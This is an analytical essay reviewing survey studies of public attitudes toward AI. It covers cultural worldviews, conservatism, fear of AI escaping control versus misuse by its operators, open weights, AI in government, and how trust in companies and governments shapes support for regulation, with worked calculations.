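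Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked why people disagree about facts on which scientists largely agree. Their results suggested that people with different worldviews form different impressions of what most scientists believe, rather than that some people respect scientists and others do not. An individualist and an egalitarian may both want to follow the experts on climate change, and each may think the experts agree with them.

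Siding with experts who seem to share one's values is a form of social trust. Worldviews and trust are therefore compatible explanations of attitudes to AI, because a worldview helps determine whom a person trusts. Some of the disagreement among AI experts is real. Well-known scientists argue publicly about how likely loss of control is, so a person can find a qualified expert on either side without misjudging the state of the field.

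### A test on AI before ChatGPT

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested whether such values predict attitudes to AI. In April and May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just taken a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech. The adults came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender, race and region. Most of the students worked in computing, though only about 12% worked directly on AI.

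The researchers measured four values with four statements each. The statements on individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. Those on risk aversion concerned risks in life generally. Those on techno-scepticism covered unease about new technology and suspicion of its makers, including the statement that new technologies are more about profits than about improving people's lives. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government.

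To separate the influences, the researchers used a structural equation model, a set of regression equations estimated together. In simplified form, theirs had two steps:

perceived benefit = *a*₁ × demographics + *a*₂ × values + error

support = *b*₁ × demographics + *b*₂ × values + *b*₃ × perceived benefit + error

"Demographics" includes age, education, income and political orientation. "Support" stands for three separate outcomes, which are support for using AI, managing it carefully and regulating it. Values can affect support directly, through *b*₂, or indirectly, by changing how much benefit people expect. The software fits the coefficients so that the relations between answers implied by the equations match those in the survey as closely as possible. A close match does not establish that values cause attitudes, because a model with the causal direction reversed might fit just as well.

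The researchers then set *a*₂ and *b*₂ to zero, which removes every path from values to attitudes, and checked how much of the variation in answers the model still explained.

| Outcome | Variation explained by the full model | Variation explained without paths from values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
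| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Removing values from the model reduced the explained variation in support for regulation by more than half. It hardly changed the explained variation in support for using AI, because perceived benefit remained in the model and predicted that support well. Values still matter to support for using AI, but much of their influence comes from shaping how much benefit people expect from it.

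The drop from 20.1% to 8.4% is the best evidence that values matter for AI regulation, but it is a poor measure of how much cultural worldviews matter. The researchers removed all four values together, and two of them, risk aversion and techno-scepticism, are not worldviews in Douglas and Wildavsky's sense. The table does not show how much the other two, individualism and egalitarianism, would explain on their own. One of the techno-scepticism statements was also that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable". People who agree with this can be expected to want AI managed carefully, so their agreement does little to explain why they want it.

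Perceived benefit was much more weakly related to support for regulating AI than to support for using it. Older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to see it used, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. People can therefore be wary of AI without wanting the government to restrain it. The researchers suggest that support for AI rules reflects people's views on regulation in general, including their individualism and political orientation, more than their views on AI.

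### Why egalitarians supported AI

Individualism predicted more support for AI, as Kahan's work on other technologies would suggest. Egalitarianism did too, which was surprising because egalitarians have usually been more sceptical of new technology. Among the general public, egalitarianism even predicted more support for autonomous weapons.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. A person who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced might prefer an automated decision. Respondents had read a short description saying that autonomous weapons could keep service members out of danger but might also lead to a reckless arms race. Among the students, egalitarianism predicted less support for these weapons. The researchers think campaigns within the AI community may have reached the students but not the wider public.

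Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers. Earlier versions of Kahan's scales included statements worded in both directions, so that agreeing with everything would not produce a high score. A short version of these scales proved unreliable in two small pilot surveys, so the study kept only statements that an individualist or an egalitarian would agree with. A habit of agreeing could then raise a person's scores for egalitarianism, individualism and support for AI all at once. Risk aversion also predicted more support for AI, which is odd unless a similar effect was present. The habit cannot explain all the results, because techno-scepticism was also measured by agreement and predicted less support. Excluding inattentive respondents made little difference, but this does not rule out the habit, since attentive people can have it too.

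If egalitarians did welcome AI in 2021, they may not do so now. Few respondents then had used a chatbot that could write essays or computer code, and disputes about AI companies' power and data centres have since become part of national politics. The survey is therefore best treated as a baseline. The nearest later evidence comes from Palm and colleagues, who found in 2025 that concern about AI varied with a preference for precaution over unrestricted innovation. That preference resembles techno-scepticism more than egalitarianism or individualism, so the finding does not show whether egalitarians have changed their minds.

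### Conservatism and aversion to AI

Political conservatism offers another test of cultural cognition theory. American conservatives tend to be individualists and, in some samples, hierarchists. Both groups usually dismiss technological risks, so the theory suggests that conservatives should be relaxed about AI. However, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five studies in which more conservative people were more averse to AI.

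In the first study, 400 American online workers rated how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. Controlling for age, gender, income and education, more socially conservative participants were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases (standardised coefficient −0.13) and with self-driving cars (−0.19). They also saw both uses as riskier. Castelo and Ward suggest this is because conservatives are more sensitive to threats in general.

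That explanation fits their other results fairly well. In the second study, conservatives trusted AI slightly less (coefficient −0.04) with tasks that have serious consequences, such as flying a plane, but not with trivial ones, such as recommending films. In the third, conservatism was associated with higher perceived risk for a self-driving car (0.27) but not for music recommendations (0.04). Something else that conservatives have in common could also explain these links.

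The effects are small. In the first study, conservatism alone accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort. It had no significant link with the perceived risk of AI in general, even though participants had just read that AI might develop its own goals and harm people. So the study gives little reason to think conservatives were more afraid of losing control of AI, rather than just more uneasy about its use in cars and hospitals.

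Castelo and Ward also tried to make AI in healthcare more appealing to conservatives. In the fourth study, participants read either that it would make care fairer or that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity. The purity argument did not significantly raise support among conservatives, and among liberals average support was lower with the purity argument (7.07) than with the fairness argument (7.90). The fifth study recruited only conservatives and added appeals to tradition and loyalty, which also had no effect, so appealing to values that predict an attitude does not necessarily change it.

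The conflict with cultural cognition may come from what "conservative" measures. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model, individualism predicted more support for using AI, while a conservative political orientation predicted less. Conservatives may like free enterprise, which would increase their support for AI, and dislike rapid change, which would reduce it. A single left-right scale combines these attitudes, so its relationship with support for AI could reverse if one of them became more prominent. Neither study should be read as a description of today's parties, since Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans.

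### How well the theory has held up

Cultural theory has its longest record in research on the environment. Borozdina and colleagues, citing Xue and colleagues (2014), report that egalitarians see more environmental risk than individualists and hierarchists do. In Borozdina and colleagues' own sample of 558 people in Arkansas, the four worldviews, together with age, gender, education and income, explained only about 13% of the variation in environmental concern and 12% in views on how fragile nature is.

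The theory held up less well in Seoul, where Borozdina and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,374 people. They measured how consistently people answered the statements on each scale using Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 0 when the answers are mostly unrelated and close to 1 when they are highly consistent. Alpha for the hierarchism scale was 0.68 in Arkansas but only 0.36 in Seoul, too low to treat its three statements as a measure of one worldview. The other three scales were reasonably consistent.

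A worldview scale can be internally consistent in different places and still predict different attitudes in each. Individualists in Arkansas were less concerned about the environment than other people (coefficient −0.36 on a scale from 0 to 10), while those in Seoul were more concerned (0.21). Perhaps individualism is associated with hostility to environmental rules only where political conflict has linked them. The questionnaire was not Kahan's, and neither survey asked about AI, but the results are a reason not to assume that American findings about worldviews and AI apply elsewhere.

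Researchers also disagree about what happens when the public is told about a scientific consensus. Cultural cognition theory predicts that opposing groups will move further apart, because each will interpret the news to suit its values. The psychologist Sander van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that this prediction has largely failed. He was responding to Kahan, who had reanalysed an experiment on such messages and called their apparent success an illusion.

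The nanotechnology results and van der Linden's claim could both be right. A balanced list of benefits and risks lets readers choose what to emphasise, while a statement that nearly all scientists agree leaves less room for interpretation. News about losing control of AI is usually closer to the balanced list, because experts disagree and the worst outcomes have not happened. The polarising effect is therefore more plausible for AI than for climate change, but the direct evidence for it comes mainly from a few hundred people who read two paragraphs about nanotechnology in 2006.

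### Whether worldviews add anything to party and trust

Values seem to explain some differences in attitudes to AI that political orientation does not. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues included a liberal-to-conservative scale among the demographics in their model, but the variation it explained in support for regulation still fell by more than half when they removed the four values. This is not conclusive, because one five-point question is a rough measure of politics, and techno-scepticism may account for much of that drop.

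The model did not include trust in particular companies or government agencies, which leaves open whether worldviews explain anything beyond institutional trust. One of the values, techno-scepticism, partly measures distrust, since people who think technology companies care mainly about profits doubt those companies' goodwill. Some of the apparent influence of values may therefore be distrust of companies.

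Adding trust to the equations would not fully solve the problem. If egalitarian values make people fear AI by making them distrust large companies, holding trust fixed would hide that effect. A researcher could instead describe the same AI system to everyone, but randomly vary whether the description says a company or a government agency controls it. If the theory is right, egalitarians should see more danger under company control and individualists should see more under government control, even among people who support the same party.

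## Fear of AI itself and fear of the people who control it

People who say they fear losing control of AI may be afraid of the system or of whoever is in charge of it. A reliable off switch would help if the system stopped following its operator's instructions, but not if the operator misused the system.

### Machines or people

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When respondents had to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. At least 25% of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but more worried about people than about agents. They may have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus, which could threaten survival without anyone losing control of a system.

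Quinnipiac's question also doesn't show how many people fear both, because respondents had to choose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in another September poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many people with that worry probably told Quinnipiac that they fear the people who use AI more.

Distrust of the industry was about as common as concern about survival. In Quinnipiac's sample, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", against 21% with some trust and 3% with a lot. Since 74% distrusted the leaders and 73% were concerned about survival, at least 47% of adults gave both answers. About 54% would have given both if the answers were unrelated, so these totals don't show whether distrust and concern are linked. To show a link, a pollster would have to compare concern among people who distrust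 the leaders with concern among people who trust them.

Quinnipiac also gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is close to the eight in ten who, Labow reports, want the government to prioritise human control. A larger share, 86%, supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even when told that this might slow development.

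These answers do not show which danger people had in mind. A pause until safety can be evaluated makes most sense to someone who fears the system itself. An evaluation offers less reassurance to people who mainly fear the system's owners, because testing shows little about how a company or government will use it.

### Sixteen concerns compared

"Humans using AI to do harm" covers criminals as well as companies and governments, so the 52% does not measure institutional distrust. A survey by the website Clearer Thinking, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, separates some of these fears. In October 2025, 403 Americans recruited online rated their concern about each of 16 possible problems from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

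*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a survey in which misinformation ranked as the top fear, followed by scams and manipulation. Third was authoritarian control, in which regimes or other powerful entities use AI for surveillance and repression. Job losses came fourth, followed by the concentration of power in a few hands, autonomous weapons, and ceding more and more control to AI systems. Superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, ranked below all of these.

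Two of the top five concerns, authoritarian control and the concentration of power, are about institutions that already have power or would gain it. The two highest-ranked concerns are mostly about strangers, and a person can fear a scammer who clones her daughter's voice while trusting her government completely.

The ranking is weaker evidence about fear of losing control, because no item describes loss of control in the strict sense. A society can cede control to AI gradually while every system does what its operators want. A superintelligent system might obey its makers. Autonomous weapons kill without meaningful human oversight, but an army has to decide to use them, so fear of them may be partly fear of military misuse. The order below the top three is also uncertain, because many neighbouring items have averages too close to separate with a sample of 403 people.

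People who feared one thing tended to fear the others too. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and one underlying factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in answers. Travis M. treats these as two separate pieces of evidence for a general level of concern about AI, but they are nearly the same fact. If every pair of the 16 concerns had a correlation of exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for

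(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 51%

of the variation. The correlation itself could reflect a general feeling about AI, or a habit of choosing high or low numbers on a repeated scale. In either case, the public does not seem to consist of one camp that fears machines and another that fears their owners.

The two fears also do not divide left from right in this sample. More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about inequality (*r* = −0.22) and discrimination (*r* = −0.16), but conservatism had no significant link with the other 14 concerns, including authoritarian control. Conservatives and progressives may still have different culprits in mind, because the wording of the authoritarian control item covers both regimes and other powerful entities.

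### Whether creators can control their systems

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes closer to asking about loss of control. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on its 2023 supplement, which surveyed 1,099 American adults from online panels between May and July. Only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of current and future versions, according to the Sentience Institute, the nonprofit research organisation that runs the survey. Even fewer, 23%, trusted AI companies to put safety over profits.

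One question is mainly about competence and the other about motives, and Americans expressed about equally little trust in both. The remaining 73% and 77% were not all distrustful, because respondents could also answer "not sure". The questions also overlap, since a company that puts profits first may lose control of a system it could have contained by spending more.

Pauketat and colleagues also asked respondents whether they agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. A person who doubts today's creators may still agree, because she thinks that control is possible but that today's companies will not achieve it. Her fear of losing control comes from distrust, and putting better people in charge would reduce it. A person who thinks that nobody can control such systems would be just as afraid whoever was in charge, as Sjöberg's objection to the trust shortcut implies.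 *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses regression to examine how trust and perceived risk relate to support for regulation in the AIMS data.

### How distrust adds to each fear

A simple calculation shows how doubts about competence and doubts about motives can both make AI seem dangerous. Let *p* be the chance, in a person's opinion, that an AI system escapes its operators' control. Let *m* be the chance that the operators misuse the system if they do keep control of it. Harm can then come about in two ways. Either the system escapes, or it does not escape (which has a chance of 1 − *p*) and the operators misuse it. The perceived danger is the sum:

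danger = *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*

Doubts about the operators' competence raise *p*, because careless or ignorant operators are more likely to lose control, and doubts about their motives raise *m*. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about the danger because one of them trusts the operators less.

In an illustrative example, Anna distrusts the operators' motives and puts *m*, the chance that they misuse the system if it doesn't escape, at 0.30. Ben trusts them and puts it at 0.05. Both think the system has a 0.10 chance of escaping. The danger is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37 for Anna and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145 for Ben. The table shows how these figures change if engineers halve the chance of escape or new laws halve the chance of misuse.

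| | Anna (*m* = 0.30) | Ben (*m* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger at first | 0.37 | 0.145 |
| After halving the chance of escape | 0.335 | 0.0975 |
| After halving the chance of misuse | 0.235 | 0.1225 |

Better technical control reassures Anna less than Ben. It removes a third of the danger that Ben sees but less than a tenth of what Anna sees. Her absolute reduction is also smaller (0.035 against 0.0475), because she expects the people who control the systems to misuse some of those that no longer escape. Limits on the operators would reduce the danger Anna sees by almost four times as much as better technical control would. For Ben, better technical control reduces the danger by about twice as much as the limits. In general, a person gains more from halving whichever of the two chances she thinks is larger.

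Anna's position could be worse than this if better control makes misuse more tempting. A dictator, for example, has little use for an army of AI agents that might disobey. If the engineering that halved the chance of escape also raised the chance of misuse from 0.30 to about 0.34, Anna would be no safer than before.

The difference between Anna and Ben depends on treating all harms as equally bad. Suppose both think an escape would be ten times as bad as misuse, perhaps because it could kill everyone. With each escape counted as ten harms, halving its chance reduces the danger by almost the same amount for both, 0.485 for Anna and 0.4975 for Ben, though Anna would still see more danger remaining. Distrustful people should therefore care nearly as much as others about technical control if they think a runaway system would be far worse than a tyrant with an obedient one.

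The two chances are also harder to separate in practice than in theory, because greed can raise both. A company that cuts corners to make money is more likely to lose control of its system. The calculation leaves out outsiders, such as the scammers near the top of Clearer Thinking's list. Pollsters seldom ask people to estimate either chance, so it is unclear whether anyone combines their fears this way.

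Most measures of trust capture at most one of the two doubts. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a large survey on whether Americans trust various organisations to develop and manage AI in the public's interest. That question asks about motives, and the paper suggests that later studies look at competence, transparency and honesty. In an exploratory analysis, distrust of institutions did not necessarily predict opposition to developing AI. One reason may be that the survey measured only one of the doubts. Another may be that some distrustful people want someone else to control AI, or want AI to run the institutions they distrust, rather than wanting less AI.

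### Giving AI to everyone

One response to distrust is to make AI systems available to everyone, so that no company or government can keep them to itself. Developers can do this by publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and alter the model. People who favour open weights often trust the public more than the few who would otherwise be in charge. If Anna thinks a single operator has a 30% chance of abusing its power, she may well prefer that nobody have that power alone.

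An obvious reply is that open weights replace one operator with many, and it may take only one of them to cause a disaster. Suppose that 100 groups can run a dangerous system, and that each has only a 1% chance of misusing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

This is more than twice the chance that Anna gave the single operator, even though each group is thirty times less likely than that operator to misuse the system. The same arithmetic applies to losing control, because the least careful group may be the one whose system escapes. Publication is also practically irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

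Supporters of open weights can answer that these misuses would be less harmful, because one group among a hundred cannot easily dominate the other 99 when they have equally good systems to defend themselves. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which harm people have in mind. Repressing a whole country takes police, prisons and access to everyone's data, so ordinary citizens with their own AI systems may be a useful check on a government that tries it. But wide access increases the danger of someone spreading a deadly virus, since that might take only a few people and the defenders might not be able to produce a vaccine in time.

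Some opponents of open weights would rather have existing institutions control advanced AI, even though they accept that those institutions may be corrupt. They argue that corrupt officials usually want money and power, and gain nothing from a catastrophe that would kill them too. This is a reasonable argument about extinction, but it works poorly for dictatorship because corrupt officials have a great deal to gain from one. It is therefore unlikely to persuade people whose main fear is authoritarian control.

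Open weights would not remove powerful institutions. The most capable systems need large numbers of expensive chips, so the owners of data centres could run many more copies of the same model than anyone else. This would give them more power than the people who distrust them.

### Preferring AI to officials

Other people who distrust officials want AI to take over the officials' work. The Jakarta Post (2026) describes the idea of replacing politicians with disinterested and incorruptible AI as tantalising and terrifying. AI has no relatives to appoint or elections to win, so voters who think politicians serve themselves might expect it to govern more fairly.

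Polls by IE University in Spain seem to show that many Europeans would give AI some of the power politicians now hold. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that the university surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries in January 2019, and a quarter of them preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. In the same survey, 70% said that unchecked innovation could do more harm than good. Lowyat's *survey most europeans favour replacing lawmakers with artificial intelligence* reports that in a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of parliament with AI. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were opposed. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers, linked the result to a sense that politics is getting worse and that politicians are to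 blame.

The 2021 poll may have exaggerated the demand for AI because it asked whether people favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) points out that someone who only wants fewer politicians could say yes.

König tested directly whether unhappiness with politics predicts support for AI in government. He surveyed 1,115 Germans from an online panel, who rated six uses of AI on a five-point scale. The uses ranged from routine paperwork and advice to ministries and members of parliament to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. Only routine paperwork scored above the middle of the scale. Support for the last two uses was very low on average, though about 10% of respondents gave them a score of three or more.

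Participants also reported how satisfied they were with democracy, how alienated they felt from politicians, and how much they trusted five institutions, including parliament, the courts and the parties. König found little sign that the most discontented people were the keenest for AI to govern, as they should have been if distrust drives that support. None of the measures of discontent predicted support for AI in administration or as an adviser. People who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more supportive of AI replacing politicians, but alienation and distrust of institutions had no significant independent link to that support.

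König's conclusion that support for AI does not come from political discontent is slightly too strong. Satisfaction with democracy and trust in institutions overlap, so controlling for one can hide the influence of the other. When he entered the measures one at a time, lower trust in institutions also predicted more support. But the effect cannot be large, because his model explained only 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians, and discontent was only one part of that model.

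What people wanted from democracy mattered more. Those who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions were less willing to let AI decide, and so were populists, whom König defined as people who want politics to carry out a single popular will. People who were content to leave politics to professionals were more supportive, as were those who thought politics should simply give citizens what they ask for. A preference for government by experts made no difference, perhaps because people who hold it have human experts in mind. General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for the less ambitious uses.

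Other studies suggest that most people want AI to assist officials rather than replace them. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports surveys in Britain and Japan in which people accepted members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing over democratic decisions to it. Biały and colleagues describe a German experiment in which participants saw decisions made entirely by AI as illegitimate, and found AI more acceptable when it supported human decision-makers. They also review a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which enthusiasm for AI decision-making was highest among business and government executives (47%) and lower among manufacturing and service workers (35%). One would not expect executives to be the most enthusiastic if anger at those in power were the main reason to want AI in charge.

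Even if AI replaced officials, people would still have to build it and decide what it should aim for. Wuttke and colleagues note that AI systems have no self-interest but can still depart from a government's goals because of biased data or badly specified objectives. Governments also often depend on outside suppliers for these systems. Voters who prefer AI because they think officials are corrupt would then have to trust the companies that supply it, and three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of such companies.

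Taking away officials' power to overrule an AI would prevent them from misusing it, but would also make any mistake in the AI's goals permanent, because they could no longer correct it. Anna put the danger at 0.37 with people in charge, so she would have reason to hand over power only if she thought the chance of such a mistake was lower. She would have to rely on the system's makers for an estimate of that chance.

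## How distrust of companies and of governments affects support for regulation

People who distrust AI companies tend to see more danger in AI, as the trust shortcut implies, and so have more reason to want regulation. People who distrust the government have more reason to doubt that regulation would work, because the government would write and enforce the rules. Someone who distrusts both has more reason to want regulation but less confidence that it would work.

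A small calculation shows how the two paths can cancel out. Suppose a person values a rule by how much danger she expects it to remove:

expected benefit = perceived danger × share of the danger that the rule removes

Suppose a voter who trusts both AI companies and the government puts the chance of serious harm from AI at 0.20. She thinks a licensing law would halve that risk, a reduction of 0.10, and she supports the law in proportion to how much it reduces the risk. After a scandal destroys her trust in the companies, she raises her estimate of the risk to 0.40, so the law would now reduce it by 0.20. Later she loses trust in the government too and decides the law would remove only a quarter of the risk. The reduction falls back to 0.10, and her support returns to its original level. If other people reasoned the same way, a pollster who compared those who trust both institutions with those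 who distrust both would find no difference in support, even though each kind of distrust had a large effect.

Distrust of the government could also increase support for rules. A person who expects officials to use AI for surveillance will see more danger in it, and may want laws that bind the state. But she may also expect a regulator to abuse its new powers, a harm the formula leaves out. Distrust of companies should therefore increase support for regulation, but distrust of the government could increase or decrease it.

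### Why people might want rules from corrupt officials

Aghion, Algan and colleagues argued in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that people in distrustful societies want more government control of the economy even though they know the government is corrupt. They compared up to 57 countries and found heavier regulation where fewer people say that most others can be trusted. Differences in this trust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business. The pattern did not hold among poor countries.

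They explain this with a model in which some people are "civic" and others are not. A business with an uncivic owner harms everyone else, for instance by polluting, and the harm always exceeds the value of what the business produces. Voters therefore want officials to restrict who may open a business. But the officials come from the same population, so in an uncivic society they take bribes for permits.

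An example with invented numbers shows why voters might still prefer officials who take bribes to no officials. Suppose that nobody is civic, that potential businesses' outputs would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit, and that each business would do 1.2 units of harm. If an official charges a bribe of *b*, only the share 1 − *b* of owners who would produce more than *b* can afford it. The official's income, *b*(1 − *b*), is highest when the bribe is 0.5. Half of the businesses then open, with an average output of 0.75. The bribes do not change the total, since the officials gain what the owners lose.

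| | Share of businesses that open | Output | Harm | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100% | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.70 |
| Corrupt officials sell permits | 50% | 0.375 | 0.60 | −0.225 |
| The state allows no private business | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the society Aghion and colleagues describe, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Corrupt regulation is harmful there, but having no regulation is three times worse. Voters want even more regulation, although they know that corrupt officials would run it.

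The argument applies only partly to AI. In the model, halving the number of businesses halves the harm, but one company may be enough to cause an AI disaster. In the earlier example of 100 groups with a dangerous system, stopping half of them would reduce the chance of at least one misuse only from 63% to 39%. Bribery would also favour the companies with the most money, which are probably the ones building the most capable systems. Finally, the model assumes that production under state control harms nobody, which people who expect the state to use AI against its citizens would reject.

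Aghion and colleagues tested the model on individuals using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. They controlled for age, gender, education, income and country. People with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.20 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for the government taking more responsibility for providing for people. Those with no confidence in civil servants scored only 0.03 points higher, which could be due to chance. So people who distrusted officials did not want less from the government, which they would have if doubts about the state were decisive.

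But the researchers tested each kind of distrust in a separate regression. People who distrust civil servants often distrust companies too, and distrust of companies makes them want more government. The 0.03 could therefore combine a negative effect of distrusting officials with a positive effect of distrusting companies, as in the licensing example.

The collapse of communism provides evidence that people can want the state to do more even when they distrust it. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 percentage points more in the formerly communist countries than in other developed countries. Support for government ownership of business also rose more there, by nearly half a point on a ten-point scale, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. In a 2006 survey of these countries, 81% of households said corruption had increased since 1989.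 Having lived through the transition explained the change better than measures of unemployment and economic growth did, which is some evidence against the explanation that people wanted state ownership back because they had lost their jobs.

### Trust in the state compared with trust in companies

*Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (Pitlik and Kouba, 2014) included both kinds of trust in the same regression. It used surveys of more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries between 1990 and 2008. The outcome measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, combined views on state ownership, the government's responsibility for people's welfare, and whether competition is harmful.

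People who trusted companies more wanted less intervention, with a standardised coefficient of −0.12. Those who trusted state institutions more wanted slightly more intervention, but the coefficient was only 0.02 and barely distinguishable from zero. The signs match the two paths, but the coefficient for trust in companies was about six times as large as the one for trust in the state.

Pitlik and Kouba also found that generalised trust, meaning trust in people in general, has no fixed effect on support for intervention. It depends on whether a person trusts the state more than companies. With both kinds of institutional trust measured from 0 to 1, their estimate was

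effect of generalised trust = −0.004 + 0.052 × (trust in the state − trust in companies)

Among people whose trust in the state exceeds their trust in companies by 0.5, generalised trust (trust in other people) is associated with 0.022 more support for intervention. Among those who trust companies more by the same amount, it is associated with 0.030 less support. People who distrust others but trust the state more than companies therefore want less intervention than trusting people with the same opinion of the two institutions, which contradicts the claim that distrustful people always want more regulation.

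These effects are small, and the causation may partly run the other way. A person who believes in free markets will probably think well of companies and oppose state ownership for the same reason. Controlling for where people placed themselves on a left-right scale hardly changed the results, but one question is a crude measure of views on markets. Support for state ownership is also very different from support for AI safety rules, since people can oppose state ownership of a chemical plant and still want it inspected.

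### Support for slowing or banning AI

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 AIMS survey of American adults to test how distrust of companies and of governments affects support for controlling AI. They measured support for slowing AI by averaging three answers: whether respondents supported public campaigns to slow it, supported government regulation that slows it, and did not oppose such regulation. Three more answers measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on the development of sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans, on scales from 1 to 7.

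The researchers measured trust in AI companies by asking about it directly and by using the questions about safety, profits and control that the Sentience Institute reported. They measured trust in AI itself by averaging people's trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. Their measure of perceived risk combined respondents' agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction with their agreement that it may harm them, other Americans and future generations.

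Bullock and colleagues then estimated three models. The first included only demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI and explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% in support for bans. The second added the three kinds of trust, and the third added perceived risk. The table gives the standardised coefficients from the second and third models.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
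|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

The company coefficients fit the first path well, in which people who distrust companies want restrictions mainly because they see more danger. Controlling for perceived risk halves the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI, and removes the link with support for bans. But a general dislike of AI influencing all these answers would produce the same pattern, and the survey cannot rule this out.

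The coefficients for trust in government seem to fit the second path. They associate higher trust with more support for both policies, as we would expect if people who trust the government think rules will work. Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this is true only in a restricted sense, because these people are not more supportive on average.

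### Why the sign of government trust changes

Trust in government has almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05). It predicts greater support only when the regression also includes trust in companies and trust in AI. This happens because the three kinds of trust are correlated: 0.50 for government and companies, 0.39 for government and AI, and 0.67 for companies and AI.

Anyone can reconstruct the regression from these figures. Let *g*, *c* and *a* be the standardised coefficients for trust in government, companies and AI. A predictor's correlation with the outcome equals its own coefficient plus the coefficients of the other predictors, each multiplied by its correlation with that predictor. Trust in companies and trust in AI have correlations of −0.41 and −0.46 with support for slowing AI, so the equations are:

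*g* + 0.50*c* + 0.39*a* = −0.05

0.50*g* + *c* + 0.67*a* = −0.41

0.39*g* + 0.67*c* + *a* = −0.46

The solution is *g* = 0.23, *c* = −0.29 and *a* = −0.36. The published coefficients are 0.23, −0.27 and −0.37, and they differ slightly because the full model also controls for demographics. The first equation shows where the positive sign comes from:

0.23 − 0.14 − 0.14 = −0.05

With trust in companies and trust in AI held constant, people who trust the government more are more likely to support slowing AI (0.23). But people who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, and each of these goes with less support (−0.14). Together, these two associations slightly outweigh the first, so overall, people who trust the government more are slightly less supportive of slowing AI.

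The size of the government coefficient also depends on how researchers measure trust. Bullock and colleagues averaged three answers, but only one was about trust, specifically how much respondents trust governments as one of the parts of AI systems. The other two were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules effectively. Many respondents apparently thought governments had this power but didn't trust them. On scales from 1 to 7, the average was 3.1 for trust and 4.8 for effective enforcement.

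With the trust question alone, the correlation with support for slowing AI is −0.28 instead of −0.05. Its correlations with trust in companies (0.68) and trust in AI (0.62) are also higher. Solving the equations again gives a government coefficient of only about 0.11:

0.11 − 0.16 − 0.23 = −0.28

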